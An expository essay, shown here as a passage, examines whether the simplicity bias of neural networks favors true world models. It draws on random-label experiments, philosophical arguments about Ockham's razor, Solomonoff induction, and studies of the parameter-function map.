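# Does a simplicity bias in neural networks favor true world models?

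## What the question asks

Simplicity bias is the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions out of the many that fit their training data. Researchers often cite it to explain why networks predict well on data they weren't trained on. Some also expect a network with this bias to learn a correct internal picture of the world, because they think the simplest account of the data is likely to be true. Whether that follows depends on how training works and on what it would mean for something inside a network to be true.

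### Networks, training and interpolation

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the color values of an image's pixels, and returns another list, such as a score for each of ten labels. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) describes the standard design, in which the input passes through layers that each multiply their input by a table of weights, add constants, and apply a simple nonlinear operation. The most common operation replaces every negative number with zero. With this operation, the network's function consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and the weights determine where the creases lie and how each piece tilts.

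Training usually starts from random weights. An algorithm, usually some version of stochastic gradient descent, measures the network's error on examples with known answers (the training data) and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Researchers then test the network on examples they held back (the test data). A network generalizes if it does well on the test data, whereas a network that has only stored the training answers has memorized them. Interpolation means fitting the training data perfectly, including any noise and mislabeled examples.

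Many different functions can interpolate the same training data. A large network has far more weights than training examples, so there are typically infinitely many settings of the weights that fit every example. Many of these settings compute functions that disagree elsewhere. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can match any labels on *n* examples of *d* numbers each. Their construction orders the examples along a single direction, puts one bend in the function just before each example, and then sets the slopes one after another so that the function matches every label. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of cats, ships, trucks and seven other classes, has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 weights would be enough to label every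 training image correctly. The function's answer on a new image would depend only on where that image fell along that direction.

### The random-label experiment

Nobody trains networks by that construction, so it might not have mattered in practice. Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training can also end in memorization. They replaced the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones, so a truck might be labeled a frog, and trained three common image networks on the result with unchanged settings. The runs below used no regularization, the usual techniques for discouraging complicated solutions. On the real labels, all three networks reached 100% accuracy on the training images.

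| Network | Weights | Test accuracy, real labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Plain network, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

With ten classes, blind guessing scores 10%. The random labels slowed training by only a small constant factor, and networks also fit images of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network matched 95.2% of the random labels.

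The Inception network fit its training images perfectly with both true and random labels, but its accuracy on new images was 86% in the first case and no better than chance in the second. Fit alone therefore cannot explain its success on new images. Nor can the idea that training reaches only a limited set of functions, too few to fit noise. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that the network should then have made errors on the randomly labeled training images, and it made almost none.

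An inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to one function rather than another when both fit the data equally well. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias toward functions that are simple by some stated measure, such as the length of the shortest program that computes them. The random-label experiment is good evidence that networks have some inductive bias that helps on real images, but showing that this bias is toward simplicity takes separate evidence.

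Because the experiment also compared different labels, it left open whether every perfect fit to the *real* labels generalizes. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) showed in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them* that some generalize much worse than others. They trained ResNet18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10 from random starting weights, and it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 84.8% on the test images. When they made the same kind of network memorize random labels before training it on the correct ones, it also reached 100% on the training images but only 56.0% on the test images. Adding distorted copies of the images and a penalty on large weights nearly closed the gap in test accuracy (94.7% against 94.2%). The inductive bias therefore belongs to the whole training procedure, including the starting weights and regularizers.

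Even ordinary test data may not distinguish one fit from another. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the usual test, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2% on cases where the subject and object trade places, such as recognizing that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it could return many predictors with similar expected error on data like the training data. This becomes a problem when those predictors behave differently out of distribution, that is, under conditions that differ systematically from those of training. *Position: Understanding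 LLMs Requires More Than Statistical Generalization* (2024) argues that even the lowest attainable test error does not single out one large language model.

Larger models may vary somewhat less from one training run to another. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared language models that differed only in the random choices made during training. The models' predictions diverged sharply at one stage, and only the larger models later converged again. But the paper compared predictions of the next token of text, and models can agree on those while differing on rare cases like the doctor and the lawyer.

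### The no-free-lunch theorem

No inductive bias is good for every problem. The classic argument is the no-free-lunch theorem from *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (Wolpert, 1996), which shows that all learning algorithms have the same error rate on unseen cases when averaged over every possible labeling of those cases.

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates the no-free-lunch result with oatmeal. Suppose that a bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, and that these features determine whether it tastes good. A learner has tried six of the eight kinds of bowl, which leaves four possibilities for the other two: both good, both bad, or one good and one bad in either order. Whatever the learner predicts, it will be right about both in one possibility, right about one in two, and wrong about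 both in the last. Its average error across the four possibilities is one half. Flipping a coin has the same average error, and so does a rule that always predicts the opposite of the pattern so far.

The result depends mainly on the averaging, which treats every labeling as equally likely. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming a world where past cases carry no information about new ones. They see no reason to grant that assumption and say Wolpert must justify it. A weaker result holds without it: any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another does well. So a preference for simple functions can help only where the world suits it, and mathematics alone does not guarantee that ours does.

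### Two definitions of a world model

One definition of a world model starts from latent variables, the unobserved quantities that produce the observed data. In a board game, the data might be a list of moves and the latent variables might be the positions of the pieces. In *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) write *z* for the latent variables and *x* = ψ(*z*) for the data, where ψ is an invertible and possibly very complicated function. A network turns *x* into an internal representation Φ(*x*). It has learned the world model if Φ(*x*) = *T*(*z*) for every *z* that can occur, where *T* comes from a fixed set of simple transforms. If the set contains only the transform that changes nothing, the network must recover *z* exactly. A larger set could also allow linear transforms, such as a change of units.

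Without the restriction to simple transforms, almost any representation that keeps all the information would qualify, since some complicated *T* would always connect it to *z*. Even so, the data do not single out the latent variables without further assumptions, because other variables, related to the true ones by a complicated transform, can account for the same observations equally well. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability. Zhang, Chen and Chen turn to simplicity because a bias toward simple functions might select among variables that fit the data equally well.

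Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, use a network's behavior to judge whether it has a world model. They define a world model as a set of states and a rule that assigns each input to a state. In the board game Othello, for example, two different orders of moves can lead to the same position and so belong to the same state. To test a trained network, they give it a small new task whose answers depend only on the state, such as an arbitrary 0 or 1 for each position, and examine how it extrapolates to unseen inputs. Over many such tasks, the network should make the same prediction for two inputs in the same state and typically different predictions for two inputs in different states. Both requirements are needed, because a network that always answered 0 would meet the first and fail the second.

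Good predictions on the original task satisfy neither definition. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives the example of a program that could predict every board position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences. It would be odd to say that the table contains a model of the game. Researchers often study what a network represents internally with a probe, a small model trained to read some quantity, such as the board position, from the network's activations. A successful probe can mislead because the quantity may have been just as easy to read from the raw input, in which case the network did nothing to extract it. The network may also carry the quantity in one part of its activations and compute its output from another.

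Intervening on a network can show whether it uses the information a probe finds. Li and colleagues cite a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews, in which one unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. The network wrote negative text when the experimenters fixed that unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The unit therefore affected the output, but it did not determine each next character, so it was at most a partial model of the reviewer.

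"True" can therefore mean three things, which can be illustrated with astronomy, the example Vafa and colleagues use. A network trained on planetary orbits might make correct predictions, as Kepler did from the geometry of ellipses. It might also contain the correct variables, the masses and relative velocities of Newton's mechanics, in a form that a probe can read. Or it might contain those variables and compute its predictions from them. A world model in the full sense requires the third, in which the network both internally represents the variables that generated the data and uses them. The difference matters in practice because Newton's variables carried over to new problems, while Kepler's ellipses predicted orbits very well but helped little with anything else.

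### The argument in three links

The case for expecting true world models from a simplicity bias runs as follows:

1. Networks favor simple functions among those that fit their training data.
2. Simple functions tend to be accurate on new data.
3. Functions that are simple and accurate contain the true structure of whatever produced the data.

If all three hold, the bias is truth-conducive, meaning that it makes true conclusions more likely than they would be without it.

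Few researchers reject the first link outright, but they disagree about where the preference for simplicity comes from. Liu and colleagues take their result as evidence that explicit regularization causes much of the preference that others attribute to the training algorithm.

The claim that simple functions tend to be accurate is more contentious. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that ties the simplicity of an individual function to its performance on new data, and they add that the ranking of functions by simplicity depends on the language used to write them. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, defend the link on the empirical grounds that real datasets compress far better than random ones and that networks are also biased toward compressible patterns. Others think that the bias suits only some domains and that the link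 holds only in those.

Someone who thinks simplicity can at most improve prediction will reject the step from accuracy to true structure, even if they accept every step before it. The view that the bias selects shortcuts, features that predict well in the training data but fail when conditions change, also counts against this step. A network that told ships from trucks by the blue of the water would be using a simple rule that works on most photographs, without representing a ship at all.

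## The philosophical case that simpler theories are likelier to be true

Scientists have long preferred the simplest theory that fits their evidence, a preference known as Ockham's (or Occam's) razor after the medieval thinker William of Ockham. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) distinguishes a practical version of the razor from a stronger one. The practical version needs little defense. The stronger version holds that people who prefer simpler hypotheses are more likely to end up with true ones, and only this version would mean that a network's simplicity bias helps it reach the truth.

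Many early defenders of Ockham's razor thought it worked because God or nature produces a great many phenomena from a few causes, according to Steel's review of Elliott Sober's 2015 book *Ockham's Razors*. Philosophers who no longer accept that view have had to look for other reasons to trust the razor.

### Simplicity as a basic principle

The Oxford philosopher Richard Swinburne holds that we need no further reason to believe that simpler theories are likelier to be true. *Is Simplicity Evidence of Truth?* (2007) quotes the thesis of Swinburne's 1997 book that if theories of equal scope (those making claims of similar range and detail) predict the data equally well and fit equally well with background knowledge, "the simplest is most probably true". Swinburne calls this an ultimate a priori principle, meaning that we know it without learning it from experience and that nothing more basic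 supports it.

Kelly (2004), in *Ockham's Razor and the Highway to the Truth*, compares a fixed preference for simplicity to a broken thermometer. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is correct whenever it is 20 degrees, but nobody can learn the temperature from it. Similarly, someone who always picks the simplest theory would pick it whether the truth was simple or complicated.

One reply is that nobody can learn from experience without some fixed preference among theories. In *The Simplicity of Physical Laws*, the philosopher of physics Eddy Keming Chen (2022) applies this to the laws of nature. He compares Newton's law *F* = *ma* with a rival that is identical up to some time *t* and afterwards becomes *F* = (8*m*⁹ − *m*⁵/7 + π*m*³ + *km*² + *m*)*a*. If *t* is in the future, all our evidence fits both laws equally well. Yet everyone expects *F* = *ma* to hold tomorrow, and the question is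 what justifies that expectation.

Chen's answer is that we rely on the expectation that the laws are reasonably simple. Chen's principle of nomic simplicity ("nomic" means "relating to laws") is that simpler propositions are likelier to be laws, other things being equal. The traditional answer is that nature is uniform, but Chen tries three readings of this and finds that none helps. Our evidence is not uniform, since no two experiments are exactly alike and we trust a theory more when very different experiments support it. The contents of the universe are not uniform either, because the core of the sun is nothing like the surface of the earth. The laws might be uniform in the sense that they apply everywhere and always, but so does the strange rival, whose formula mentions *t*.

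The principle is about laws because a version about truth would contradict the rules of probability. Consider Einstein's equation for general relativity, and a looser theory that permits every spacetime the equation permits plus a few random others. The equation is simpler. But the looser theory is true whenever the equation is, so the equation cannot be more probable. Karl Popper raised this problem against an early Bayesian defense of simplicity. Chen's solution is that the equation can be likelier to be a *law* without being likelier to be true. If *L*₁ is the equation and *L*₂ is the looser theory, the probabilities are consistent in this order:

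P(*L*₂ is a law) < P(*L*₁ is a law) ≤ P(*L*₁ is true) ≤ P(*L*₂ is true)

Swinburne's restriction to theories of equal scope seems to avoid the contradiction in another way, by leaving such pairs out of the comparison.

Chen also describes rival theories that no actual observation will ever distinguish. In the usual theory of electromagnetism, charged particles move through a field that obeys Maxwell's equations. The rival theory has no field, only particles and an enormously complicated law that lists the value the field would have had at every place and time. Chen argues that if we are justified in rejecting the rival, simplicity must be a guide to what the laws are, because nothing else distinguishes the two theories.

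That argument will persuade only people who already think we are justified. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson, in *Ockham Efficiency Theorem for Stochastic Empirical Methods*, object that the true theory might have many independent parts, so scientists should find out whether the world is simple rather than assume it. Chen answers that finding this out would itself require induction, which David Hume showed we cannot justify without circularity. We have to begin with some assumptions, and we already make others of the same kind, such as that our senses do not systematically deceive us. Chen considers the principle a fallible guide, since the actual laws may be less simple than the ones we come to accept. The argument therefore makes a good case that science depends on a preference for simplicity, but it gives no independent evidence that simpler theories are more likely to be true.

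Simplicity is also hard to define. Langtry (2011) argues in *Swinburne on the Simplicity of Theism* that Swinburne's account often measures simplicity by how many properties a hypothesis postulates, and that the idea of postulating a property is deeply problematic. For example, it is unclear whether a theory of mass and velocity also postulates momentum, which is their product. Chen accepts that simplicity is vague and has several dimensions, including the number of adjustable constants and the length of the axioms, but thinks it is enough that people agree on clear cases, as they do about *F* = *ma* and its rival.

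### The Bayesian Occam factor

We can use probability theory to favor some simple models without first assuming that they are likelier. In Bayesian reasoning, each hypothesis starts with a prior probability. We multiply it by the likelihood, which is the probability of the data if the hypothesis is true, and then rescale the results to add up to one. If two hypotheses have equal priors, the one with the higher likelihood ends up more probable.

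Suppose we toss a coin ten times and compare two models of it. The fair model fixes the probability of heads at 1/2. The adjustable model allows any probability of heads θ between 0 and 1, and treats all these values as equally likely beforehand. Under the fair model, every particular sequence of ten tosses has a probability of (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1024. Under the adjustable model, we have to average the probability of the sequence over all values of θ. For a sequence with *h* heads this gives

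∫₀¹ θ^*h* (1 − θ)^(10 − *h*) dθ = *h*! (10 − *h*)! / 11!

| Heads in the sequence | Probability, fair model | Probability, adjustable model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/1024 | 1/2772 | 2.7 to 1 for fair |
| 6 | 1/1024 | 1/2310 | 2.3 to 1 for fair |
| 7 | 1/1024 | 1/1320 | 1.3 to 1 for fair |
| 8 | 1/1024 | 1/495 | 2.1 to 1 for adjustable |
| 9 | 1/1024 | 1/110 | 9.3 to 1 for adjustable |
| 10 | 1/1024 | 1/11 | 93 to 1 for adjustable |

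The adjustable model includes the fair coin as a special case, so its best value of θ always fits at least as well as the fair model does. Five heads still favors the fair model, because the adjustable model also spreads its probability over lopsided results. It gives every number of heads from zero to ten the same probability, 9.1%, while the fair model gives 24.6% to five heads and only 1.0% to nine. Statisticians call the penalty for spreading probability this way an Occam factor. The penalty grows with more data of the same kind. A sequence with 50 heads in 100 tosses favors the fair model by about 8 to 1.

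This is a penalty on flexibility, not on the length of a model's description. A model that fixes the probability of heads at 0.4983716205 takes longer to write down than one that fixes it at 1/2, but it also beats the adjustable model by 2.7 to 1 when there are five heads. The number of adjustable quantities doesn't determine the penalty either. If θ can only lie between 0.4 and 0.6, the adjustable model still has one adjustable quantity and its description is slightly longer, but the fair model's advantage shrinks to about 1.07 to 1.

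Kelly and Mayo-Wilson call Bayesian arguments for simplicity circular, because they assume that simple possibilities are more probable. In the coin example, equal priors for the two models put half the probability on the single value 1/2 and spread the other half across every other value, so the range from 0.69 to 0.71 gets only 1%. Someone who began with odds of 10 to 1 for the adjustable model would still favor it by 3.7 to 1 after seeing five heads in ten tosses.

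A defender can reply that the ratio of 2.7 to 1 does not depend on the priors of the two models, so five heads should raise everyone's confidence in the fair coin. As Steel explains, Sober treats a simpler hypothesis as better supported on these grounds, without assuming that it is true or was more probable in advance. I think this answers the charge of circularity for the comparison. But the ratio does depend on how the adjustable model spreads probability over θ, as the range from 0.4 to 0.6 showed, and nine heads would have counted against the simpler model. The calculation shows how data can favor a simple model over a flexible one, but not that the truth is usually simple.

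### Solomonoff's prior

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to cover every pattern a computer could produce. The task is to predict the next digit in a sequence of 0s and 1s. Imagine feeding random digits, chosen by tossing a fair coin, into a universal computer, which can run any program. The chance that the input begins with a particular program of ℓ digits is 2^−ℓ, so a 10-digit program has a weight of 1/1024 and a 20-digit program has a weight of about one in a million. The prior probability *M* of a sequence *x* is the total weight of the programs whose output starts with *x*, where we leave out any program that merely adds digits to a shorter one that already does the job:

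*M*(*x*) = Σ 2^−ℓ(*p*)

The probability that the next digit will be 1 is then *M*(*x*1)/*M*(*x*). After 01010101, for example, a program that prints "01" forever is usually shorter than one that prints "01" four times and then does something else, so it has more weight and the method predicts a 0.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this method's total expected error is at most −log₂ *W*, where *W* is the weight of the process that generates the data. The error of each prediction is the information lost by using the predicted probabilities instead of the true ones, and the total is the sum of the expected errors over the whole infinite sequence. If *W* is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, for example, the total is at most 100 bits. The predicted probabilities must therefore converge to the true ones.

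The theorem assumes that the process generating the data is effective, which roughly means that a program can approximate its probabilities ever more closely. Solomonoff's method also predicts by averaging over many programs, and the theorem does not imply that the program with the greatest weight describes the real process. If two programs would print the same digits forever, no amount of data can distinguish them.

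Some writers have treated the theorem as a proof of Ockham's razor. They reason that the method prefers simple sequences and is reliable in almost every case, so a preference for simplicity leads to reliable predictions. Sterkenburg argues that this is circular. The objection relies on a result by Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2013), who proved that Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the Bayesian predictors that give some prior weight to every effective process, provided the weights are effective. Any Bayesian predictor with a countable list of hypotheses converges to the truth if the truth is on the list, and its total error stays within the same limit of −log₂ *W*. In these terms, the argument shows only that predictors which assume an effective process are reliable when the process is effective.

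That conclusion doesn't depend on giving short programs more weight. If we reversed the weights of the thousand simplest processes, so that the most complicated of them counted most, the predictor would still converge, although with a different limit on its errors. By the result of Wood and colleagues, it would even be one of Solomonoff's predictors for some other universal computer. Which sequences count as simple depends on the choice of computer, and other measures of simplicity have the same problem of language relativity.

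Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, finds that a more modest defense also fails. This defense, which resembles one Sterkenburg suggested in 2016, is that Solomonoff's method does as well as any method we could follow. It fails because nobody can carry out the method, for a reason that goes back to an argument Hilary Putnam made in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can build a sequence by always choosing as the next digit one that the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and picking the digit, yet the predictor never learns the pattern. So no predictor that a computer can run succeeds on every computable sequence, and Solomonoff's method succeeds on all of them only because no computer can run it.

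The usual reply is that the method is an ideal that real methods can approximate. A similar reply to the worry about the choice of computer is that the method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice, because the data eventually overwhelm the initial weights (*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, 2016). But *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2023) points out that these replies conflict. Computable approximations do not always converge, so anyone who relies on them can no longer say that the choice of computer eventually stops mattering.

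### Kelly's argument from changes of mind

Kelly (2005), in *Learning, Simplicity, Truth, and Misinformation*, calls the textbook defenses of Ockham's razor "wishful, circular, or irrelevant" and proposes a different one. Kelly claims that scientists who prefer simple theories take the most direct route to the truth, even when the truth is complicated.

Suppose we want to know whether a law is linear, quadratic or of some higher degree. Even a large set of measurements from a very flat parabola can look like a straight line, so there is no limit on how long we might have to wait for a sign of curvature. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson call such a sign an effect, and they assume that scientists do not lose an effect once they have found it. A linear law has a complexity of 0 because it requires no new effects. A quadratic law has a complexity of 1, a cubic law 2, and so on.

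Suppose the data look linear so far, but a scientist announces that the law is quadratic. If the data keep looking linear, the scientist must eventually switch to the linear law, because otherwise they would never reach the truth if the law is linear. Curvature might then appear, and they would have to switch back, changing their mind a second time. A scientist who began with the linear law would have changed their mind only once. More generally, jumping ahead to a theory of complexity *n* can require *n* + 1 changes of mind, whereas working up from the simplest theory requires at most *n*.

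The Ockham efficiency theorem generalizes this example. It covers methods that eventually reach the truth and never give an answer the data have refuted. It assumes that each theory predicts a single set of effects, and it excludes certain problems in which some sequences of ever more complex theories end sooner than others. Under these conditions, scientists who follow one kind of method change their minds the fewest times in the worst case, at every level of complexity. They accept a theory only if it is the single simplest one compatible with the effects seen so far, and they keep it as long as that remains true. They may suspend judgment before accepting one. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson extend the result to methods that choose theories partly at random, which do no better.

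The theorem does not imply that this policy always wins. If the curvature appears right after the impatient guess, the patient scientist has to change their mind and the impatient one never does. *Occam's Razor*, an online notebook on the subject, also describes the definitions of terms such as "complexity" and "faster" as less than compelling, but presents these as problems that further work could solve.

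Fitzpatrick (2013) raises an objection that is more serious for the question of truth, arguing in *Kelly on Ockham's Razor and Truth-Finding Efficiency* that the theorem gives us no reason to be confident that the recommended theory describes the world accurately. We rely on our best theories when we build bridges, so we need to think they are at least roughly right. Kelly and Mayo-Wilson maintain that avoiding needless changes of mind is more than a convenience. They compare science to a fighter jet chasing a target, which may have to zigzag but should not fly loops. That is a fair defense of the policy, but I don't think it meets Fitzpatrick's objection. The patient scientist has followed the best route whether no effects remain to be found or a hundred do, so they cannot infer from following it how many remain.

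### Sober's appeal to background assumptions

Sober doubts that any general argument for simplicity will work. Sober (1990), in *Let's razor Ockham's razor*, starts from Bayes's theorem, which implies that evidence *E* makes hypothesis *H*₁ more probable than *H*₂ exactly when

P(*E* | *H*₁) P(*H*₁) > P(*E* | *H*₂) P(*H*₂)

Simplicity does not appear in this formula, so it can matter only by affecting the likelihoods or the priors. Sober argues that whether it affects them depends on facts about the subject being studied. Even the priors, where we have them, must come from what we know about the world.

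Sober's example comes from evolutionary biology. Sparrows and pigeons have wings and iguanas do not, and we assume the common ancestor of all three had none. If sparrows and pigeons are each other's closest relatives, wings could have evolved once, on the branch that leads to both. If sparrows are more closely related to iguanas than to pigeons, the same pattern takes at least two changes, such as wings evolving separately in pigeons and sparrows. Biologists' principle of parsimony favors the family tree with fewer changes.

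Whether the evidence favors the more parsimonious tree, which pairs sparrows with pigeons, depends on how often wings are gained or lost. If gains and losses each have a probability of 0.1 on every branch, the observed pattern has a probability of 8.1% on that tree and 0.9% on the tree that pairs sparrows with iguanas, so the evidence favors the more parsimonious tree by 9 to 1. If the probability of each change is 0.5 on every branch, the pattern is equally likely on both trees and favors neither.

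Parsimony can even pick the wrong tree. Suppose that on the tree that pairs sparrows with iguanas, the chance of gaining wings is 0.3 on each of the separate branches to pigeons and sparrows, and that every other change on either tree has a chance of 0.01. The evidence then favors this less parsimonious tree by about 9 to 1. Sober (2012), in *Elliott Sober Responds on Foundations of Simplicity*, says that biologists often have data for which the most parsimonious tree differs from the tree with the highest likelihood.

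The background assumptions that Sober relies on also need support. We know how often animals gain or lose wings only by generalizing from earlier observations to unobserved cases, and Chen would say that this generalizing relies on a basic preference for simplicity. Chen also argues that explaining simplicity in other terms doesn't help us choose between rival theories that fit all the evidence, such as the two theories of electromagnetism. Sober would presumably reply that we cannot get probabilities from ignorance, so without relevant background knowledge we have no grounds for preferring the simpler theory. I find Sober more convincing about ordinary scientific questions, where people can check the assumptions, and Chen more convincing about the assumptions that checking has to start from.

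### Applying the arguments to a trained network

Swinburne's and Chen's principles are about theories, so they would apply to a network only if it contained something like a theory. A network that labels photographs computes scores from pixels, and no law of nature has that form. A network trained on planetary orbits is a better candidate, because it could in principle represent Newton's law of gravity. Even then, the principles would apply only if the functions that training favors were also simple in the sense physicists care about, at least in clear cases.

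Even this would not be enough, as the two theories of electromagnetism show. One includes a field and the other does not, but they agree on every actual observation. Two networks could likewise compute the same function while representing different variables internally, and a bias toward simple functions would not favor either one. To favor the network with the true variables, training would also need a bias toward simple ways of computing the function.

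The Occam factor depends on averaging over all the values an adjustable quantity could take, but training normally ends with one setting of the weights. Applying the argument to networks would therefore require showing that training tends to reach the functions such an average would favor. The penalty would also have to distinguish among the functions a single network could learn, since the random-label experiment showed that the flexibility of the whole model cannot explain which function it learns.

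Researchers have also tried to connect networks to Solomonoff's method directly, for instance in *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025). But a trained network is a predictor that a computer can run, so Putnam's argument applies to it and Solomonoff's guarantee does not. Sterkenburg adds that any such predictor counts as an approximation to Solomonoff's method if we choose the universal computer to suit it. Calling a network an approximation therefore tells us little about how well it will predict. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) also warns that in systems less powerful than a universal computer, the simpler of two hypotheses that explain the data may be much less likely than the other. Any link between simplicity and probability in a network would have to be supported by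 evidence about the network's own bias and the data it learns from. Even if Solomonoff's guarantee applied in full, it would cover only the network's predictions, not the variables inside it.

Kelly's theorem is harder to apply. It concerns an inquirer who receives new data indefinitely, holds one theory at a time and eventually reaches the truth. Engineers usually train a network on a fixed dataset and then stop. We could treat a series of networks, each trained on more data than the last, as one long inquiry. We would still have to show that the series converges to the truth, and that each network computes the simplest function compatible with the effects found so far. Even then, we would know only that the series was taking an efficient route to the truth, and we would have no particular reason to trust the network we have now.

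Sober's view requires only specific knowledge of how the data came about, not a general link between simplicity and truth. For example, someone might know that planets move under a force with a short formula, or that a board game has a few fixed rules. With that knowledge, they could work out whether a simple function is likelier to be correct in that domain. The answer might differ for photographs, orbits and text, and a network's success in one would be weak evidence about the others.

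## The case that networks have a razor that suits the world

Some researchers think experiments can show a link between simplicity and accuracy in neural networks that the general philosophical arguments could not. They argue that networks are strongly biased toward simple functions even before training, and that the data people collect from the world mostly follow simple patterns. If both claims are true, networks predict well because this bias suits the data.

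### Drawing weights at random

Each setting of a network's weights makes it compute some function, and many settings make it compute the same one. The parameter-function map takes each setting to its function. Researchers can find out which functions a network favors by drawing its weights at random many times and recording the function it computes each time.

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) did this in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Their network had seven inputs and one output, each 0 or 1, and two hidden layers of 40 units. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 combinations. A function assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The network could compute almost all of them.

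Some of these functions came up again and again in ten billion draws, which would almost certainly have produced no repeats if all the functions were equally likely. Their frequencies followed Zipf's law, under which the tenth most common function appears a tenth as often as the most common one. Extended to all 2¹²⁸ functions, the law gives the most common function a probability of 1.1% and implies that probabilities vary by a factor of about 10³⁹. Only the top of that range was observed, because ten billion draws are too few to measure how rare the rarest functions are.

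To measure simplicity, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of its 128 outputs and calculated the string's Lempel-Ziv complexity. This measure comes from file compression, and it roughly counts how many new patterns turn up as one reads along the string. A string of 128 zeros scores very low, and a string of coin tosses scores high. It stands in for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the string, which no computer can calculate in general. All the common functions had low complexity, as a general bound predicts:

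P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*aK*(*f*) + *b*)

Here *K*(*f*) is the estimated complexity of the function, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. Dingle, Camargo and Louis had derived the bound for many kinds of maps, including the one from RNA sequences to folded shapes. The idea is that if the map itself is simple, a short program can calculate how common each output is and give the most common outputs the shortest codes. A common output therefore always has a short description.

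### The objection from counting

The bound implies that complex functions must be rare, but not that simple functions are common. It describes what form a bias would take, but as Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that a map has any bias.

A more serious difficulty is that there are far more complex functions than simple ones. The number of functions with complexity *K* grows roughly as 2^*K*. Suppose that the probability of an individual function halves with every two extra bits of complexity. A function that is 20 bits more complex than another is then 1,024 times less likely. But there are about a million times as many functions at the higher level of complexity, so random weights are about 1,024 times more likely to produce a function at that level than one at the lower level. The network would therefore nearly always compute something complex, even though any individual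 simple function is more likely than any individual complex one.

*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature Communications* in 2025) dealt with this by measuring the total probability at each level of complexity. The networks again had seven binary inputs, but had ten layers and used the function tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The strength of a tanh network's bias depends on how widely its random weights vary. When they vary a lot, the network becomes chaotic, meaning small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer.

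When the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the total probability was nearly the same at every level of complexity, because the probability of each function fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grew. When the standard deviation was 8, the network was far more likely to compute complex functions. Even then, each of the simplest functions was about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. Both networks were biased toward individual simple functions, so the objection is right that such a bias is not enough.

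A flat distribution favors simple functions that fit the training data, even though it gives simple functions as a group no more probability than complex ones. A complex function picked at random has only a 1 in 2⁶⁴ chance of matching 64 given labels, so 64 examples rule out nearly all of the probability on complex functions. A simple function that fits the labels starts with a large amount of probability under the flat distribution and keeps all of it.

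### Weakening the bias

Because the bias was adjustable, Mingard and colleagues could test whether it is what helps networks predict. They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 input combinations until the networks made no errors on them, then tested them on the other 64. They repeated this from 1,000 random starting points for each target function. The network with the stronger simplicity bias made far fewer errors when the target was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex. A third learner, which picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data, did no better than chance on any target.

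All three learners do no better than guessing when averaged over every possible target, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies. Nearly all of those targets are complex, so the simplicity bias helps only if the targets people care about are unusually simple.

In a further experiment, Mingard and colleagues separated the bias from capacity, which is how flexibly a class of models can fit arbitrary data. They discarded every learned function whose complexity exceeded a set limit. When the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners usually could not fit the training data. As the limit rose above the target's complexity, the random learner's errors rose steadily, but the strongly biased network's errors hardly changed because it rarely chose the newly allowed functions. This explains how a network that can memorize random labels can still do well on real ones.

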